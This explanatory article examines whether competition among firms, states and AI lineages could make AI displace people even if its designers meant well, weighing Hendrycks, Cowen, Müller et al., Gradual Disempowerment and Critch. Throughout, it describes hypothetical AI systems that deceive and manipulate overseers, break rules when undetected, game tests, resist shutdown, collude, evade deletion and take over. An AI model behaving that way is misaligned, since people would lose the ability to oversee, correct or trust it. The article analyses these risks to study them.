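# Selection pressure and designers' intent: would competition lead AI to displace people even if its makers meant well?

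## What it means for competition to select AI systems

The debate over selection pressure and designers' intent is about where the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes from. Selection pressure is anything in the environment that makes some kinds of system spread faster than others, whether or not anyone intends it. Customers exert it when they switch to the cheaper of two AI models, and so does an army when it buys whichever system reacts faster. Designers' intent is what the people who build or deploy a system want it to do and bring about. Some writers expect competition between companies, states and AI systems to determine which systems spread, and think cheap, efficient AI could push people aside even if every developer meant well. Their opponents answer that outcomes depend on the aims of particular developers, users or AI systems, or that people keep enough control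 over selection to steer it.

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, made an early version of the argument in a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published it on 13 June 1863. Butler had obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on machines and evolution in the nineteenth century.

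Butler held that people were making their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that in the end man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because people look after the animals they use, and machines would need people to feed them, mend them and build their offspring. But this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, which people might well bring about themselves out of self-interest. He demanded the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

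Writers on both sides of the dispute quote Butler's letter. Lo and Zhao (2026) open *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* with its sentence about kindness and ask whether dependence on people is enough to produce such kindness. Boudry and Friederich, who doubt that competition need make AI systems selfish, quote the lines about supremacy and the horse and the dog in *The Selfish Machine?*. They add that many early predictions of this kind rested on a mistaken picture of evolution as a climb towards perfection. Butler also wrote that among machines, "subservience to the use of man" has played the part that natural selection plays among plants and animals. On this account, a machine survives by being useful to somebody. Whether that protects people in general depends on whom the machine serves and who is harmed.

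### Three conditions

Butler's analogy becomes literal under conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out a century later. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals differ from one another (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and their offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves. None of the principles refers to genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work as well as biological inheritance.

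For AI models, variation comes mainly from training. Developers change the data, the size of the model or the behaviour they reward, so two models from one laboratory may differ in how readily they refuse requests or how long they work before asking for input. An AI system's fitness is how much people copy, deploy and fund its design in the next round. If flattery keeps customers, a flattering model is fitter than a frank one, whether or not it is better.

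AI systems can inherit traits from earlier systems in several ways. A company may start its next model from the last one's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's behaviour), or it may discard the weights and keep the training recipe. It may also distil a model, which means training a new one on the old one's outputs. A rival may imitate a product that sells. A line of AI systems that pass on weights, recipe or policy from one version to the next is called a lineage, and none of the systems in it needs to intend to reproduce. Lo and Zhao describe lineages as replicating through deployment and distillation, varying through training, and competing for computing power, capital and attention.

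Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Lewontin gave the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the mixture still grows. An AI boom with enough customers and capital for everybody would therefore not stop selection. Fitness also depends on the surroundings. Lewontin reported test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to multiply strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. An ordinary strand and a mutant both doubled every minute, but with an inhibitor in the mixture, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0.

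These conditions are weak. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI development will satisfy them, and Boudry and Friederich accept this but maintain that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. A population that meets the conditions undergoes some selection, but meeting them does not determine how strong that selection is or which traits it favours.

### Selection that nobody intends

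Companies, unlike bacteria, consist of people who make plans, but the economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that the outcome of competition need not depend on those plans. He was writing against the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit, because he thought that under uncertainty no firm can tell beforehand which action will do so. But firms that make a profit stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whether the survivors reasoned well, copied another firm or were lucky.

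In his illustration, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where traffic will continue, even though none of the travellers knew. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic will change without any driver changing route.

In another of his examples, wages rise and every businessman reports that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the average ratio of labour to capital falls anyway. If AI becomes cheaper than staff, the same reasoning implies that the economy would have fewer jobs, even if no manager decided to replace a worker with a machine.

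Alchian drew a parallel with biology in which imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. He did not deny that people act with purpose, and he thought motive and foresight could produce the same result as selection, but were not necessary for it. On his account, a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one. It has to do better than its actual competitors, who may all be performing well below their best. A company can therefore spend money on caution and survive, as long as no rival makes that spending ruinous. How much room AI companies have for such spending is an empirical question that Alchian's argument does not settle.

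Long survival does not prove fitness either. Alchian illustrated this with a coin-tossing game borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. With enough contestants, some last by luck, so an AI company's market lead is, by itself, weak evidence that its habits put it there.

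### Weighing selection against redesign

To ask whether selection outweighs intent, one needs a way to pull the two apart. George Price published one in 1970. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average, from one round to the next, into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in a type of system, z̄ is its average over all systems, and Δz̄ is the change in that average. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) defines the fitness of a type, w, as its number of descendants divided by its number of ancestors, and w̄ is the average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if types with more of the trait multiply faster and negative if they multiply more slowly. Δz is the difference in z between a type and its descendants, and E denotes an average over the ancestors.

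The average trait value changes because some types leave more descendants than others and because descendants differ from their ancestors. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, treats the first part as selection and the second as all other change, including change during transmission. An earlier paper in the same series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), weights each parent by its fitness in the second part, so a change in a fast-multiplying type counts for more.

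An example with invented numbers shows how the parts work. Of 1,000 AI systems, 900 are cautious (they stop and ask a person before a risky step) and 100 are not. Caution takes time, so cautious systems multiply by 1.5 in each round of copying and funding, and incautious ones by 2.0. After one round there are 1,350 cautious systems and 200 incautious ones. The cautious share has fallen from 90% to 87.1%, even though nobody switched off a cautious system and their number grew by half. If z is 1 for a cautious system and 0 for an incautious one, the average fitness is 1.55 and the covariance is −0.045. Dividing the covariance by the average fitness gives −0.029, which is the fall of 2.9 percentage points in the cautious share. The transmission part is zero because every system passed on its character unchanged.

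To hold the cautious share at 90%, the designers need 1,395 cautious systems out of 1,550, so they have to convert 45 of the 200 incautious descendants, or 22.5%. The transmission part is then +0.029 and cancels the selection part. They must do the same in every round. If they convert none, cautious systems lose their majority in the eighth round. If they convert only 10% each time, the cautious share falls until it settles at 40%, and if they convert 25% or more, the incautious share falls towards zero. Biologists know a reversed form of this balance, in which selection improves a trait and imperfect transmission degrades it.

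People's intent can influence the outcome through how they redesign descendants, and also through fitness, because people can decide which systems get copied. If buyers, insurers or regulators hold the growth of incautious systems to 1.5 a round, the covariance falls to zero and the cautious share stays at 90% without any redesign. If they hold it to 1.2, the cautious share rises to 91.8%. Spiegelman's inhibitor worked the same way, changing which strands multiplied faster without changing the strands themselves.

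The dispute is over how much people can control selection by redesigning AI systems and setting the criteria for choosing them. People who fear selection expect competition to move faster than redesign, and to put any buyer or government with stricter criteria than its rivals at a disadvantage. Their opponents say that people already set the criteria because they choose which models to copy. Lo and Zhao, who take the evolutionary danger seriously, agree that people currently have considerable influence over which AI systems spread.

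The equation cannot be used to decide who is right. It is an identity, exact for any two populations in which descendants can be traced to ancestors, so it forecasts nothing. Frank reports that critics have likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that one must always score one goal more than the opponent. He replies that rewriting a quantity in another form can reveal relations that were hard to see before. But he agrees that the general equation lacks the information to follow a population through several rounds without added assumptions about fitness. The loss of the majority in the eighth round depends on the assumption that the multipliers stay at 1.5 and 2.0. In a real market, customers learn, governments pass laws and an accident can ruin a product's reputation, and any of these could raise or lower the multipliers.

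### What spreads, and what people stand to lose

Arguments about selection often leave unclear what spreads. Sometimes it is companies and states, which compete for customers, revenue or security and shrink or copy the winners when they fall behind. Sometimes it is AI lineages, which spread as people deploy and fund them. It can also be a way of organising work. For example, companies can copy one another's practice of letting an AI agent approve invoices without a human signature, and the practice can outlive both the company that began it and the first model to do the job.

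One of these units can succeed while another fails. A company that drops its AI supplier for a cheaper one may grow while the abandoned lineage dies out, and the practice of handing work to AI may keep spreading whichever lineage does the work. Selection on one unit can even oppose selection on another. Lewontin's biological examples include a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. The mutant particle becomes more common than the normal one inside the cell, but a mould that carries only mutant particles dies, so selection among whole organisms limits the mutant's spread. Similarly, an AI model that agrees with everything its users say might become popular inside a company and then lead the company into ruinous decisions. So evidence that companies face hard competition does not by itself show that AI lineages do, or that the same traits will help both succeed.

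"Displacement" is equally ambiguous. It can mean that people lose their work, their influence over institutions, or the resources they live on. Butler's horse has work and food but no influence. A person who loses a job to a machine may still vote and draw a pension. Someone could also keep their job and lose the resources they live on, if rising demand for energy and land, from AI or anything else, made necessities unaffordable. An argument that establishes one of these losses needs further assumptions to establish another. For example, to get from lost work to lost resources, it has to assume that people have no adequate income besides wages.

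### Misuse, accident and structure

Discussions of AI risk have commonly divided harms into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, such as by forging a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division directs attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the AI or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers risks that arise from the incentives acting on many parties rather than from one party's malice or one system's fault.

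Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 as a historical illustration. On one reading of the First World War's origins, which historians still contest, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped start and widen a war that many of them entered defensively. The trains ran as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list the displacement of labour among the possible structural effects of AI, since AI might make it increasingly attractive to replace workers with capital.

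Pressure can also lie behind what looks like an accident. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had turned that system off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The case fits more than one category, because the engineers could have chosen differently but their circumstances rewarded the choice they made.

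The structural view differs from the others in how much it expects one person's behaviour to affect the risk. If the danger lies in one malicious user or one careless engineer, changing that person's behaviour removes much of it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume instead that in many situations, a change in one agent would leave the risk about the same. They use the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

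Using the invented numbers from before, suppose that ten companies each own 10 of the 100 incautious systems and one company reforms, so that the round begins with 910 cautious systems and 90 incautious ones. The cautious share still falls, from 91% to 88.3%. If all ten companies reform but a newcomer then releases one incautious system among a thousand, its descendants make up half the population after 24 rounds with the same multipliers. Even when nearly all developers mean well, their intentions only delay the spread of incautious systems unless someone changes what gets copied.

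Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore look to measures that shift everyone's behaviour together, such as regulation and legal liability within a country. They expect such measures to be harder to establish between countries, because no overarching authority exists to impose them. A single agent's aims could greatly affect the outcome, however, if that agent set the multipliers for everyone else, as a government might if it bought most of the systems, or a company might if it had no serious rival.

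## The case that competition favours AI systems over people

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, contrasts two stories about how advanced AI might arrive. In the optimistic story, a single well-meaning laboratory builds a system that cares about people, and the laboratory's intentions determine what happens next. In the competitive story, many companies and governments build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and each adopts whichever agents help it beat its rivals. Hendrycks finds the competitive story more realistic. Many useful AI systems already exist, and he expects them to improve gradually alongside one another while armies, companies and private users demand versions suited to their own purposes.

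Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the precautions people take. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and sustains altruism only in special circumstances, which he thinks AI development does not offer. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish even if some developers build altruistic ones, since the altruistic systems will spread less. Selfish systems are also more likely to take control away from people, who are then less able to stop such systems from spreading. Hendrycks does not think this is inevitable, because natural selection depends on competition, and he believes that coordination on an unprecedented scale could suppress that competition.

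### Selfishness without motives

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. A male lion that kills cubs fathered by a rival can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread, although the lion does not intend to spread them. Hendrycks says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves somebody without work is often selfish in this sense, whether or not it intends anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, also applies the term to an AI system that helps people develop more intelligent but less intelligible systems, because people end up with less control over how AI works inside.

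Under this definition, Hendrycks doesn't have to claim that AI systems want anything, but the definition is broad. A popular spreadsheet program that put bookkeepers out of work would count as selfish, and so would an agent that lied to its owner to avoid a shutdown. Companies will plausibly adopt systems that replace paid work, since that is often why they buy them. But the catastrophe Hendrycks fears requires systems that deceive people, accumulate power and resist correction. To show that selection favours these traits, he needs to explain why they would help a system spread among customers who would reject it if they noticed them.

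### From delegation to loss of control

The process Hendrycks describes begins with ordinary business decisions. An AI system does a task more cheaply and quickly than an employee, so companies hand the task over, and any company that refuses falls behind its competitors. At first people check the results, but checking costs money and slows the work, so a company that checks less can undercut one that checks more. Hendrycks also gives the example of a hypothetical war in which commanders estimate a 10% chance of losing control if they give their AI systems more autonomy, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they hold back while the enemy does not. He thinks rational commanders may take the risk, even though it could lead to human extinction.

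Once agents make important decisions, how well they compete is affected by their side-constraints, which are rules they may not break whatever they would gain. One agent's rule might be never to break the law, and another's might be not to get caught. The two would usually behave alike, but when an undetected crime would benefit an agent, only the second could commit it, so Hendrycks expects the second to do better.

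Hendrycks expects other harmful traits to spread for similar reasons. Developers train AI systems by rewarding answers that people judge to be correct, so a system can succeed by telling people what they want to hear. He also thinks capable agents will eventually manipulate their overseers on purpose. A company is more likely to keep an agent it has built into its daily operations than one it can easily switch off. An agent that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, and it can also use the influence to secure its own position.

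This could happen quickly. Hendrycks observes that evolution depends on the number of generations, and he thinks AI systems could go through millions or billions of them in a human lifetime. As AI systems take over the design of their successors, he expects the systems that programmers constrain least to improve fastest and to drift furthest from what people intended. In the invented example of 1,000 AI systems, the cautious ones lost their majority in the eighth round. That gives governments years to respond if a round takes a year, but less than a working day if it takes an hour. However, a new version counts as a generation only if something then selects among the versions, copying some and dropping others. A program might edit itself a thousand times an hour, but customers can't compare a thousand products in that time. Hendrycks's highest speeds therefore apply only where automatic tests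 or AI systems do the choosing.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to deep learning, in which a system finds its own patterns in data or through practice. They gained performance and versatility but lost much of their ability to explain what a system was doing. With large language models, it also became harder to predict what a system would learn. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its makers had tried to prevent such answers.

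This history supports the claim that developers give up safety properties for performance. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will grow more selfish, since a system that nobody can explain may still do what its user wants. Hendrycks's example of web browsers suggests that selection can be more benign. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it, but people still abandoned it because they found it slow, unstable and insecure. Microsoft's intentions did not save the browser, and users ended up with better ones.

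### Why human altruism may not extend to AI

Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry companions, and people who help strangers. So Hendrycks has to explain why the mechanisms behind this cooperation would not make AI systems cooperate with people. He thinks most of these mechanisms depend on something that people and AI systems will not share.

One mechanism is kin selection, in which a gene for helping relatives can spread because relatives are likely to carry the same gene. The biologist William Hamilton expressed the condition for this as rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Between a person and an AI system, r is effectively zero, so even a huge benefit to the person cannot outweigh a small cost to the system. Two copies of the same model, however, are about as closely related as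 possible. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection, if it operates at all, to make AI systems favour one another.

Animals and people also help those who can return the favour, or when helping improves their own reputation. Hendrycks thinks this will protect people only as long as they have something to offer, and he points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. He makes a similar point about group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. A mixed group of people and AI systems would beat a group of AI systems alone only if the people added something. Selection between groups can also make their members more hostile to outsiders, as it has among chimpanzees.

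The arguments about reciprocity and groups both assume that people will have nothing AI systems need. At present, people supply the money and computing power that AI lineages depend on, and they decide which systems to copy. A lineage that helps people therefore gets something in return. Reciprocity would fail only after people had lost or given away those powers, so Hendrycks cannot use its failure to explain how they would lose them, and he relies on the pressure to delegate instead.

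Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to count on more intelligent AI systems being more moral. People or machines would have to be able to discover moral truths by reasoning, those truths would have to be good for people, and AI systems would have to act on them. A utilitarian AI, which aims for the greatest total pleasure, might conclude that people use too much space and energy, and replace them with machines that feel more pleasure. A Kantian AI, which must treat every rational being as an end, might refrain from killing people but give no weight to whether they live well. Hendrycks suggests that developers could have an AI system simulate a parliament in which each moral theory gets seats according to how likely people think it is to be true, so that no single theory would determine what the system does.

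He is more hopeful about incentives, consciences and institutions, which people can design, but he expects selection to favour AI systems that exploit the weaknesses in each. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but an agent may learn only to pass the test. Volkswagen similarly installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests. An artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, would keep working when nobody was watching. Researchers could also inspect a system's internal workings for deceptive plans, but a system that had in effect deceived itself might sincerely report that a dangerous plan was safe.

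Even well-behaved agents can cause harm together, as when each fisher takes a reasonable catch and the stock collapses. Hendrycks therefore proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and people strong enough to restrain any selfish system. The coalition would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and would be disastrous if its AI members colluded against people. He also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, where deaths in the United States fell by 95% in twenty years. He would use many measures at once because each has gaps.

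Hendrycks ends by calling for more research on AI safety. He also asks people not to grant AI systems rights for several decades, and not to build systems that can suffer, because rights would limit people's ability to remove dangerous systems. Finally, he urges companies and states to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures". Only this last request addresses competition, the cause he identifies. The other two help people redesign or remove unsafe systems while competition continues, and by his own reasoning competition would weaken those efforts.

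### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without building a formal model, even though evolutionary biology and economics have many. In his April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he was especially troubled that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked how well tested a model should be before a prominent researcher announces such a figure.

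Cowen also thought Hendrycks's anecdotes about incentives going wrong were weak. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris that pushed children into the Seine because people gave it a steak for each rescue, and Cowen asked how often dogs do this. Hendrycks also tells of people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, a story Cowen said was probably false.

Cowen wanted any model to include two simple ideas. The first was that people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on. They had already preferred OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Some people may want a ruthless agent, but Cowen doubted that everyone does, since he does not look for ruthlessness in his own employees or research assistants.

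The second idea was that people can use contracts to control AI systems. Economists have studied how a principal, such as an employer, should pay an agent whose effort it cannot see. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average payoff, the principal can tie the whole reward to results and may get the best possible outcome. A risk-averse agent needs some protection against bad luck, which weakens its incentive to work, so it shirks too much but still does a fair amount of work. If AI systems shirked altogether, Cowen added, people might stop investing in them, which would keep the shirkers from spreading.

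Hendrycks's paper partly answers both ideas. A system can please people by flattering them, and a contract that rewards measured results also rewards a system for faking the measurements. An AI system may also please its owner by harming somebody else. If an agent concealed a company's pollution, the company might be pleased and buy more copies. Cowen claims only that people will choose and contract effectively for a while.

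But a simple model shows that an agent whose rule is not to get caught does not always have an advantage over one that obeys the law. Suppose the first agent finds a crime that would bring its owner a gain of g. The agent gets caught with probability q, in which case the owner gains nothing and loses L in fines and lost custom. On average the crime is worth (1 − q)g − qL, so it pays only if q is less than g/(g + L). If the loss is 19 times the gain, the chance of getting caught has to be below 5%. An agent that always judged this chance correctly would do at least as well on average as a law-abiding one, but an overconfident agent could do much worse. Customers might also pay more for an agent that they know cannot break the law, which would put the other agent at a disadvantage even if it never committed a crime.

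Hendrycks could answer that more capable agents will get caught less often, and that governments afraid of falling behind will impose smaller penalties. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the conditions for natural selection. He treats only the intensity of the selection pressure as uncertain, but its direction is uncertain too, because selection could favour honest agents if dishonesty is penalised heavily enough. He also doesn't estimate when people would stop choosing which systems to copy. Without some estimate of that timing and of the direction of selection, his argument gives a reason to worry but cannot support a figure like 80%. Researchers have since built a formal model of this kind of selection.

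### AI systems that can themselves evolve

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, made a related argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current work. Developers already use evolutionary methods to search for better models and better prompts (the instructions given to a model), and some agents can improve their own learning rules or deploy themselves.

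They distinguish a breeder setting, in which people decide which systems reproduce and by what criteria, from an ecosystem setting, in which selection arises in an open environment and people's control erodes. Drawing on decades of experiments with digital evolution, they say that selfish replication in ecosystem settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. This evidence is firmer than Hendrycks's anecdotes, but it concerns programs that reproduce in open environments and is less informative about a market in which companies decide what to copy.

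Cowen's satisfied customers act as breeders, so his objection is weaker if breeding can be unsafe. Müller and his co-authors think it can. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they point out that farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect people's control over their reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), their response to the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI development to domestication, adds that breeders judge complex systems by their behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures.

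They also argue that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for ways of escaping it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million unauthorised copies of an AI system, one of which is good at hiding. Each round, the copies triple in number, and then an authority deletes 99% of the ordinary ones but only half of those that hide well. After four rounds, on average, less than one ordinary copy is left, along with about five that hide well, and those keep increasing by half each round. If the authority could delete 70% of the copies that hide well, they would slowly die out. Control can therefore be imperfect, but it must remove even the most evasive copies faster than they multiply. That becomes harder if the survivors keep getting better at hiding. Boudry, who thinks AI is still far from this situation, notes in Quillette's *Why AI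 Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that people have managed to eradicate only one infectious disease, smallpox.

An evolving AI system would not have to be very intelligent to do harm. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects. Müller and his co-authors expect that any AI system that replicates efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive, because people and AI systems use the same ones. This would be the most severe form of displacement. It would happen if the system's growth continued unchecked, but a limit on energy or computing power could stop the growth earlier.

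AI could also evolve faster than organisms because an AI system can pass everything it has learned to its successors, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at work. AI can also improve by design rather than through chance mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to the way bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might similarly work out which abilities it needs to spread, then find the code for them on the internet. In the Price equation, these improvements would count as transmission, through which designers can counteract selection. If AI systems redesign their own descendants, transmission may start to work against the designers.

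Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions in evolution, rare changes in how living things store information or combine into larger units. Examples include the shift from RNA to DNA and the origin of many-celled organisms. Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be another, and could produce a new form of life. They see similarities to past transitions in the growing complexity of AI systems and in teams of agents that make it unclear what counts as a single AI. Open Forum is more doubtful and says current trends are not yet evidence of a major transition, since similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. The authors' warning does not depend on this classification, because a system that copied itself and competed with people for resources would be dangerous either way.

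They mainly recommend that people keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. They would put up barriers to replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change the selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) endorses isolating evolving systems until people have tested and understood them, but warns that a deceptive system might trick its testers into releasing it.

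Central control would be most useful against AI systems that spread by themselves. It would do less to limit the competition Hendrycks describes, in which companies and governments copy the systems. Even if an authority had to approve every copy, companies could still choose the cheapest approved system, dismiss their staff and stop checking its work. To prevent that, the authority would also have to decide what AI systems may do and who bears the losses caused by caution, and rival states would have to accept its decisions.

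## The case that institutions stop serving people they no longer need

Hendrycks expects competition to spread AI systems that deceive people and accumulate power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud later reached a similar conclusion without assuming such systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), they argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system seeks power and AI improves only gradually. They presented the argument again that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

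"Gradual Disempowerment" applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AI systems, meaning how far they satisfy what people want. It describes today's economies and governments as fairly well aligned, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's labour and thought to function, which limits how badly they can treat people. Past states seized property and committed genocide, yet they still relied on people, and the paper suggests that this reliance eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. If AI can do the work instead, that limit may disappear. According to the paper, the limit's importance is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

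### Work, taxes and attention

People supply both the economy's labour and most of its demand. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and that labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer earns money by doing useful work too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate. AI may eventually do both. Workers would then lose their wages and the power to strike, and with less to spend, they would have less influence over what companies produce. Companies would also let AI decide whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use.

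The authors expect several incentives to push companies to replace people with AI. Companies can copy an AI system in moments, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employing people also means paying taxes and social security contributions and following safety rules, and few equivalent requirements apply to AI. Expectations may speed up the change. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer of them will train as accountants, and companies will have more reason to automate.

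"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. As an invented example of the first, suppose people's spending starts at 70% of the economy and grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 30%. After 20 years people spend 81% more than before, but their share has fallen below 1%. Companies would then have little reason to care what people want. Whether absolute disempowerment would follow depends largely on wages and on who owns the machines.

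States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and run the government. A government that ruins its taxpayers loses revenue, and one that wants to crush a protest needs police or soldiers who will obey. AI companies could replace workers as the main source of revenue, and AI systems could replace soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Elections might continue, but citizens could no longer back their demands by withholding taxes or refusing to serve.

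The authors compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little from their citizens. Norway shows that such income does not have to end representation. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a state that didn't need its people at all.

A song or a political slogan survives only if people give it attention and repeat it, so their tastes help determine which ideas spread. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people as artists and even as companions, and people could then lose their influence as authors and as examples for one another. This loss of cultural influence is harder to establish than the loss of economic influence, because people would still choose what to read and whom to listen to. They would lose the influence those choices give them if AI systems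 learned to exploit their weaknesses, or became the main audience for one another's work.

### Why one loss leads to another

People often use one institution to correct another. Voters can make a government tax a company, and journalists can turn the public against a government. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken several of these checks together. A company that profits by replacing workers has a reason to oppose laws that protect them, and its profits help it influence politicians and public opinion. If it succeeds, it can replace more workers and gain more influence. A state that depends on taxing AI companies would lose revenue by restricting them. The state might also use AI to shape what citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

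The feedback could also work in people's favour. If unemployment rose quickly, angry voters might elect a government that limited automation before companies gained enough influence to prevent it. So the argument depends on how quickly people respond as well as on the connections between institutions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way for resistance to fail, but do not estimate how likely failure is.

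### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) had already imagined how such a process could end in extinction. In his scenario, several technology companies begin by selling software that examines a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies then automate one level of management after another, sometimes including the chief executive, and those that hold back fall behind.

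The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join robotic manufacturers to form what Critch calls the production web, a network that can run without outside supplies. One member develops software that can do engineering and improve the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

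People are content at first, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without records they can usefully audit. Competition law is based on whether consumers benefit, so low prices make it hard to prove harm in court. Even company directors can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the web is dangerous, people depend on its factories, which are also well defended. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, until people die out, although nobody in the story chose this outcome.

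Critch retells the story with different participants. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks also automate, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask for a shutdown, but governments could achieve one only through civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them.

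Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues if one participant drops out and does not depend on who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if somebody wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. In his story, competition to produce more keeps the process going. He recommends making AI systems and companies care more about people, reducing the competitive pressure, and finding more cooperative ways for them to deal with one another. The different versions of the story show what he means by robust, but Critch wrote all of them, so their common ending is weak evidence that a real economy would end the same way.

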